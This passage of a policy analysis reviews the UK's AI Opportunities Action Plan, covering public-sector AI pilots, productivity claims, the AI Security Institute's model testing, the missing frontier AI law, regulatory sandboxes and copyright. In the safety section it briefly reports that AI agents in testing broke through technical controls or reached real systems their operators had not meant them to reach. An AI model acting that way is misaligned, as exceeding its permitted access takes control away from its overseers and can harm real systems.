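In the scanning stage, each of Starmer's five missions would have an AI lead who understood its problems, and a central team would track what AI could do. Officials would also meet suppliers regularly to learn what was coming and explain what the public sector needed. DSIT placed the scanning team in the Incubator for AI (i.AI), the government's in-house group of AI developers, and called it a "single front door" for companies, which should help start-ups that don't know whom to approach. But a team that mainly deals with suppliers may learn more about what companies want to sell than about what citizens need, and Clifford had wanted user needs considered from the outset.

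For the pilot stage, Clifford asked for a team that could build prototypes quickly, with pay for AI roles of at least 75% of the private rate, a figure taken from a Tony Blair Institute paper. According to the Public Accounts Committee's evidence, technical architects, who design computer systems, earned 35% less in the public sector, a difference of about £30,000 a year. If that is 35% of the private salary, private employers paid about £86,000 and the state about £56,000. Clifford's minimum would raise the public salary by roughly £9,000, leaving it about £21,000 below the private one. That might persuade people who already want to work in government, but it would not outbid private employers. DSIT did not adopt the figure, although about half of the digital and data jobs that the civil service advertised in 2024 had gone unfilled.

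Purchasing rules also cause trouble at this stage, because a small company may be unable to afford the paperwork for a trial if the process was designed for a national contract. Clifford recommended a staged process, with quick access to small sums and stricter controls as spending rises. Start-ups would be paid for each round they got through. DSIT promised to "scope" the idea, and by January 2026 it had created AI Accelerator Tenders, which are meant to produce tools that work across a region within six months. It had also adopted a commercial strategy of buying from the market and setting problems for suppliers to solve.

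These changes have to counter the advantages of large suppliers. Witnesses warned the Public Accounts Committee that a few companies dominated the market and that departments could become dependent on them. When the committee asked how government was using its buying power, officials cited a Microsoft discount for the whole public sector, which the Cabinet Office called "quite groundbreaking". The discount saves money but also makes it harder for smaller companies to compete with Microsoft.

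Scaling calls for more central direction. Clifford recommended central money for a few proven pilots, national tenders for services that many separate bodies run, and code that other departments can reuse. His example of a national tender was the NHS AI Diagnostic Fund, which had allocated £21 million to twelve imaging networks covering 66 NHS trusts. Ministers now count its results among the plan's achievements. Starmer wrote in January 2026 that AI assisted with a third of NHS chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans. The fund was running before Clifford wrote the plan, so those scans are evidence that national tenders can spread a tool, but not that the plan has worked.

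Minute, an AI note-taker for government meetings, is a better test. Nearly every public body has to write up meetings, so this is the kind of opportunity the scanning stage should find. i.AI built the tool itself, and by January 2026 about 1,000 officials in 22 local authorities were using it. The local government ministry was developing it as a service for all councils. Minute had therefore spread beyond a single office, but only to a small fraction of England's more than 300 councils.

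DSIT said that Minute reduced the hours councils spent summarising meetings, but did not say by how much. A useful evaluation would include the time officials spend correcting the notes, compare officials who use Minute with colleagues who don't, and find out what users do with the time they save. It would also measure how accurate the notes are, because a council may later rely on them to explain a decision about someone's care or housing.

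DSIT set dates for the national use of other projects before it had their results. It expected to offer Extract, which turns old planning documents into usable data, to every council by spring 2026. In November 2025 it published a tender for a separate tool to help planners decide applications. It planned regional trials by May 2026 and aimed to be ready for national expansion in 2027. The goal was to halve the time that the simplest applications take. Timetables keep projects moving, but they also put pressure on officials to expand a tool after a bad trial, when a pilot is meant to let them stop.

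### Why pilots stay small

In a survey published in March 2024, before the plan, the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending, found that 37% of 87 public bodies had deployed AI and 70% were piloting or planning it. A year later, the Public Accounts Committee still found little evidence of successful large-scale use. It blamed poor data, old systems and a shortage of skills, and added that DSIT had no systematic way to gather and share lessons from pilots. Without one, departments can pay for duplicate pilots and repeat each other's mistakes.

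Clifford had anticipated this with recommendation 45, an AI Knowledge Hub where public bodies and companies could find results, case studies and reusable code. DSIT was piloting the hub when the committee reported. A website makes lessons easier to find, but it can't fund departments to copy successes or make them publish their failures. The committee was "seriously concerned" about whether DSIT had enough leverage over other departments. The Cabinet Office, which has since taken over public-sector AI adoption, will need the same leverage.

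The committee returned to the subject in October 2025, when it found adoption uneven because expertise was patchy and pointed to shortcomings in several government initiatives, including the plan, according to Global Government Forum's *Skills gaps harming public sector AI adoption, warns UK spending watchdog* (2025). City AM's *MPs urge Whitehall to prioritise AI training as digital gap widens* quotes the committee's chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, as saying that civil servants would not become "magically more productive" just because the government had bought AI platforms.

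A more recent audit, the National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation* (October 2026), is somewhat more encouraging. Auditors examined six cases at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and pensions to about 23 million people. They found valuable experiments, including the use of AI to keep child maintenance payments flowing and to produce training materials, with "indications" of better service and productivity. DWP was also testing ideas before expanding them, much as Clifford advised. But the auditors concluded that it had more to do to share what it learned, even internally.

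### The evidence for the promised gains

Clifford supports his case for adoption with two large numbers. The first is Public First's estimate of £400 billion by 2030, which comes from a report about Google, which sells AI. The second is that AI assistants can free "up to 20%" of an employee's time. That figure comes from interviews with business leaders in August 2024, as does his claim that AI can cut the time needed to produce some professional documents by 20 to 80%. A maximum drawn from interviews is a poor guide to how much time a typical worker will save.

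Surveys of businesses suggest much smaller effects so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in Britain, the United States, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three.

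The British economy produces roughly £3 trillion a year, so a 0.8% rise would be worth about £24 billion. An extra £400 billion a year would be a rise of about 13%. Clifford does not say whether the £400 billion is an annual figure. If it is a total over six years, it comes to about £67 billion a year, still nearly three times what the executives expected. The executives could be too cautious, particularly if AI keeps improving quickly, and a survey of existing firms leaves out companies founded later.

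The executives also used AI for an average of only an hour and a half a week. At that rate, a worker would have to save five hours for every hour of use to free 20% of a 37.5-hour week. Heavier users could save more, but working habits would have to change considerably.

The government's survey gives the best picture of business AI adoption in Britain after the plan. In 2025, Technopolis and IFF Research found that 16% of businesses used AI and 80% neither used it nor planned to. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) surveyed 3,503 businesses by telephone between January and April 2026. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the share using AI had doubled to 32%. Half of the users said productivity had risen modestly. Costs had fallen for 24% and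 risen for 9%, while 64% saw no immediate financial effect.

Half of 32% is 16%, so about one business in six reported a productivity gain. This is closer to Yotzov and colleagues' result than it first appears, because they counted firms that did not use AI and asked about a longer period. Both surveys rely on what managers believe, and few managers have measured their company's output with and without AI.

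The share of businesses with at least ten employees that use AI rose from 12% in late 2023 to 35% in mid-2026, according to CMS's *Rising AI Optimism, Untapped Potential* (2026), which draws on official statistics. But the Office for National Statistics found little change over the same period in the average number of AI technologies each business used. In the government survey, firms that used AI relied mainly on simple tools, especially for generating text, and only 14% of businesses considered AI highly important or critical to their operations.

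Recommendations 47 to 49 were meant to increase AI use in private firms. The government made AI adoption part of its Industrial Strategy in June 2025, appointed eight AI Sector Champions and promised to expand BridgeAI, a programme that gives firms advice and funding. The champions' adoption plans came out in June and July 2026, after the survey interviews had ended, so they can't explain the doubling in use. In the survey, 67% of firms already using AI named limited skills or understanding as a barrier, which training and advice could reduce. Among firms not using it, 65% saw no clear business case or proven return. Business Quarter's *British businesses report productivity gains from AI* (2026) describes December research by the British Chambers of Commerce in which firms reported saving staff time, and the chambers called for more help for smaller companies. Firms' own reports may interest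 a sceptical owner, but measured results from similar firms would be more persuasive.

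## Safety, regulation and copyright

Only one of the eight recommendations on regulation and safety, number 23, is mainly about the dangers of AI itself. Clifford asks ministers to keep funding AISI and to expand its research on model evaluations, foundational safety and societal resilience. Evaluations test what a model can do and what harm it could cause. Foundational research looks for ways to keep models under control, and resilience work prepares society for the models people already use. He also wants ministers to clarify quickly how they will regulate frontier models. He writes that a top priority of any such regulation should be to preserve the "capability, trust and collaboration" AISI has built up.

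### AISI's dependence on AI companies

Clifford doesn't explain why trust should rank so high, but AISI's position makes the reason fairly clear. AISI tries to test models before their release but has no legal power to demand them. A good test may require an early copy of the model, a version without its usual safeguards and help from the engineers who built it. A company that feared a fine or a ban might hand over as little as possible.

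The objection is that a body in this position has a motive to go easy on the companies, because it could lose its access by publishing an embarrassing result or by advising ministers to pass a law that they dislike. AISI has been open about its own mistakes, though that doesn't show whether it would be as open about a company it relies on. After an AI agent in one of its tests acted on real systems in 2026, AISI stopped the work, investigated and published the results, according to Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), a statement to Parliament.

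Clifford's later career has strengthened the concern. In her letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (September 2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, wrote that Clifford had taken "a global lobbying role" with Anthropic. She saw a clear conflict of interest in his plan to remain chair of ARIA. He took the job long after writing recommendation 23, so it is weak evidence of his motives at the time, but it shows how easily people move between AI companies and the bodies that deal with them.

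Goodwill has also proved unreliable. A committee found in 2024 that some developers had not given AISI access to their models for testing before release (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). Later that month the White House asked for American agencies to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI did, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The Trump administration then dropped the request (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days and concluded that AISI could no longer take its access for granted.

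Trust between AISI and the companies could not have prevented the American request, since the obstacle was another government. A British law might not have solved the problem either, because the companies would still have had to choose which government to obey. But such a law would have made a difference when Anthropic refused, because its refusal carried no legal penalty.

### Safety as a reason to adopt AI and to build it

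Clifford also values safety because it helps to sell AI. A hospital can't easily check whether a diagnostic tool works as its maker claims, so it may not buy the tool. Assurance means checking such claims independently. In Recommendation 29, Clifford asks for government-backed tools to do this and more money for new methods, partly through AISI's grants for research on "systemic" safety, which deals with the effects of AI across society.

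By January 2026, DSIT had published a roadmap for the assurance industry, set up a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory and created an £11 million innovation fund, which had not yet opened for applications. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the industry already adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy, and that the government thinks it could reach nearly £20 billion with the right support. The £11 million fund is a small start towards that growth. Assurance is also limited as a safety measure, because it can show that a product does what its maker says but may not reveal how it could be misused. A model that writes excellent code may pass every such test and still help someone hack into a bank.

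Safety is also part of Clifford's case for national AI companies. He argues that the people and countries who decide how AI systems operate, and "what values they reflect", will have huge influence over everyone else, so Britain should have companies that make those decisions. This adds to the economic reasons behind UK Sovereign AI. The American intervention of September 2026 supports his claim about influence, but his conclusion that Britain should have such companies is less secure. Parliament could regulate a company based in Britain more easily than one in California, but a government that had invested in the company would also profit from its growth, and might hesitate to delay a release.

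### What the plan leaves out

Pia Hüsch of the defence think tank RUSI said that the plan put economic growth first and shifted attention from the previous government's priorities of safety and regulation, according to The Digital Insider's *UK Government signs off sweeping AI action plan*. The plan's text supports her view. Clifford says that government must protect citizens from "the most significant risks presented by AI", but never names them. He expects AI agents, systems that plan and act to reach a goal, to arrive very soon, and discusses them only as an opportunity.

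His defence is that ministers had asked him about opportunities. They already had AISI and were preparing a separate law on frontier models. This is a fair answer to the charge that he ignored safety, but a weaker defence of recommendation 23, where he advises on regulation and asks ministers to protect a working relationship without naming the dangers the rules should prevent. The omission mattered more as time passed without the separate law.

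### More money and a narrower job

Kyle narrowed AISI's job when he renamed it in February 2025. He said in the UK government's *Letter AI Security Institute* that it would concentrate on the most serious risks and leave bias, discrimination and assurance to others. He told it to test models from any country, whether or not their developers had released them openly. Ministers also told Parliament that a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

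The narrower remit is hard to reconcile with recommendation 29, in which Clifford called for AISI to fund more assurance research. Cavanaugh and Camilleri now want AISI to support the assurance industry, but accept that this would require a political decision to widen its mandate.

On funding, at least, ministers have done what Clifford asked. AISI received £240 million in the 2025 spending review, and by January 2026 it had tested 30 frontier models. In October 2026, three months after AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, HM Treasury announced another £120 million for it. The November Budget added £500 million for frontier testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but the Prime Minister's Office gave no separate figure for AISI.

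In recommendation 30, Clifford asked ministers to consider how to use the "full potential" of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, and DSIT promised to work with the institute. In July 2025 Kyle told the institute to concentrate on defence and national security and to change its leadership. Its chief executive, Jean Innes, resigned that September. DSIT's progress report does not mention the institute.

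### The missing law on frontier AI

In its response to recommendation 23, DSIT promised more than Clifford had requested. It said it would consult on legislation to protect the public from the critical risks of the most powerful models, and that it intended to make AISI a statutory body. It gave spring 2025 as the delivery date. Parliament would then have fixed AISI's purpose in law, so a minister could no longer have changed it by letter. Statutory status would not by itself have let AISI demand models or block their release.

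In July 2025 an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, made no commitment and replied that most AI systems "should be regulated at the point of use". Lloyd of Effra (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, gave a similar answer in October. Under this approach the medicines regulator deals with AI in medicine and the financial regulator with AI in banks, but no regulator is responsible for the underlying model. Clark attributed the principle to the plan. Clifford wanted stronger sector regulators, but he also wanted clear rules for frontier models, which Clark's answer did not offer.

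In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie compares AI to aircraft. If engineers thought a plane might well crash, the state would regulate its design and not only its use. The comparison gained some force in the summer of 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI broke through technical controls or reached real systems that their operators had not meant them to reach. According to Narayan's statement, all these incidents arose in testing or development. Regulation at the point of use would therefore have come too late. Narayan also said that existing good security practice would almost certainly have prevented the incidents, which is as much an argument for enforcing that practice as for relying on it.

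His 7 September statement listed £115 million for work on biological risks and for responding to incidents with AI agents. He also promised a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to strengthen the defences of services such as hospitals and power companies. The statement contained no frontier AI bill and no plan to put AISI on a statutory footing. Two weeks later, Narayan (2026) told a Commons committee by letter that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October, he said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) that ministers would legislate "wherever necessary" but would not rely on law alone.

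Parliament has become impatient. The Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) in September. Its members wanted an oversight body with authority over the whole AI supply chain, according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026). On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee stated in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI. It identified ten gaps, including the lack of any power to obtain models, make companies report incidents or halt a release. It also pointed out that voluntary cooperation offers no remedy when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

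Burnham answered on 30 November by proposing that the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027, agree a "Manchester Compact" under which people can intervene when AI goes wrong, developers report risks and incidents, independent experts check their work, and AI serves the public good. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported two days later that dedicated British legislation would come after international agreement. So at the start of December 2026 there was no frontier AI bill before Parliament, and AISI still had no statutory footing.

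One reason to seek international agreement before passing a domestic law is that most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and they might release models late in Britain if it passed a law alone. But an international principle gives AISI no power to inspect anything until a national law puts that principle into effect. Britain will be asking other countries to accept independent checks that it can't yet require at home. The committee wants domestic law and an international convention to proceed together, which would avoid waiting for the slowest member of the G20.

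### Regulators and a licence to override them

Sector regulators need staff who understand AI if they are to supervise most of it. Under recommendation 25, ministers would fund that expertise, and under recommendation 26 they would tell regulators that enabling safe AI innovation is part of their job. By January 2026 DSIT could cite a £3.6 million AI Capability Fund and an £8.9 million Regulators' Pioneer Fund, which together equal about a twentieth of AISI's settlement. Regulators also spend on AI from their own budgets, but the two funds are modest for the bodies that ministers say should do most of the regulating.

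Sandboxes, the subject of recommendation 27, have made more progress. The medicines regulator has begun the second phase of its AI Airlock, which examines how to regulate AI that takes clinical notes or suggests diagnoses. The Financial Conduct Authority has opened a "Supercharged Sandbox" with the chipmaker Nvidia, which gives firms data, computing tools and advice while they develop products.

Clifford doubted that this would be enough. Regulators take the blame when they approve a harmful product, but rarely hear from the people who would have benefited from a useful one they delayed. In recommendation 28 he wanted all regulators to publish each year how long they took to issue guidance and decide on licences, and how much they spent on AI. If evidence showed that they still lacked the incentive to promote innovation, ministers should consider a central body with a "higher risk tolerance".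 It could license trials of AI products that override sector rules, "taking on liability for all related risks". He suggested testing the idea on a few uses first.

Suppose medical rules prevented a company from testing an AI system that adjusts patients' doses. The central body could permit a trial in one hospital despite those rules, and the state would be liable if the system harmed a patient. The patient could then claim against a defendant able to pay, and a small company could run a trial it could never insure. But the company would have less reason to be careful, because it would keep the profits while taxpayers bore the losses. Clifford does not say whether the company would remain responsible for its own negligence. The central body would also be biased towards granting licences, the opposite of the bias he wanted to correct, because it would exist to promote innovation and would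 have little to gain by refusing them.

Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government launches AI Opportunities Action Plan* describes this proposal as a transfer of powers from regulators to the new body. Clifford's wording is narrower and would keep the sector rules in place outside the licensed trials.

The AI Growth Lab, a sandbox for the whole economy, is the closest thing in government policy to Clifford's proposal. DSIT described it as a way to supervise the use of "responsible AI-enabled products that current regulation hinders". Like Clifford's proposal, it would let companies try useful products under supervision even where existing rules stand in the way. But DSIT's account of the Lab does not include the state taking on liability, and in January 2026 the Lab had got only as far as a call for evidence. Ministers had taken up supervised testing, the easier half of Clifford's idea, without waiting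 for the regulators' annual reports that were supposed to show whether the idea was needed.

### Copyright and the right to opt out

British law lets people copy works for text and data mining without permission only if the research is non-commercial and they already have lawful access to the works. A company that trains a commercial model in Britain on protected works generally needs a licence. Clifford thought uncertainty about the law was holding back both AI and the creative industries. In recommendation 24 he asked for rules "at least as competitive as the EU".

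Under the EU's copyright directive of 2019, anyone may mine works that they can lawfully access, even for profit, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use, in which case a developer needs permission. For material online, the reservation must be readable by software, such as an instruction in a website's code. The reservation does not bind universities and museums that mine works for scientific research. In a consultation opened in December 2024, British ministers favoured a similar exception, with new duties on developers to disclose what they had used.

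Writers, musicians and artists objected that an opt-out would reverse the usual rule that anyone who wants to use a work must ask first. A photographer can put an opt-out instruction on her own website but not on the many other sites that show her pictures. Opting out also doesn't affect models already trained on her work, which may produce images that compete with hers. Unless developers disclose their sources, she can't tell whether they have respected her instruction. In the government's progress statement of December 2025, 88% of respondents to its online survey wanted developers to license works in every case, and only 3% chose the opt-out. Creators had campaigned hard for responses, so the figures are a better measure of the strength of their opposition than of public opinion.

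Developers reply that a model learns patterns from millions of works and does not normally store copies of them, and that no start-up can negotiate with millions of owners. They also say that strict British rules push training abroad. Getty Images' case against the developer Stability AI partly supports this. Getty dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain, and in November 2025 the High Court ruled that the finished model was not itself an infringing copy. The present law therefore gives British creators limited protection against the largest developers, most of which train elsewhere. A looser law would mainly benefit companies that train in Britain, and it might attract fewer of them than Clifford hoped, because computing power and electricity also affect where they go.

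Requiring AI developers to disclose the works they train on is a possible compromise, because it would help creators to negotiate or sue under any copyright rule Parliament chose. Beeban Kidron led the House of Lords in repeated votes to add this requirement to the bill that became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Ministers resisted, and the Act only obliges the government to report on the subject. In that report, published in March 2026, ministers said that they no longer had a preferred option, having previously favoured the one closest to recommendation 24.

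The companion measure, recommendation 13, has progressed further. Clifford proposed a copyright-cleared data set of British media that the country could license to AI developers around the world. He suggested the BBC, the British Library, the National Archives and the Natural History Museum as partners. DSIT only partly agreed, but in June 2025 the government announced a Creative Content Exchange, a marketplace where owners can sell or license digitised cultural works. By January 2026 the exchange was running a pilot with twelve institutions, including the National Archives, the Natural History Museum and the Royal Armouries. The exchange is looser than the single data set Clifford proposed and lets each institution decide what to offer.

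His two copyright proposals partly conflict, because developers have less reason to pay for a work if the law lets them copy it for free unless the owner objects. The conflict is smallest for material that is not available online, such as scans of an archive's unpublished papers, because an exception for works that a developer can already access does not oblige the archive to provide them. Those collections are the Exchange's best prospect whatever Parliament decides. A novelist whose books are already widely available online could lose much more from the exception and gain much less from the Exchange.
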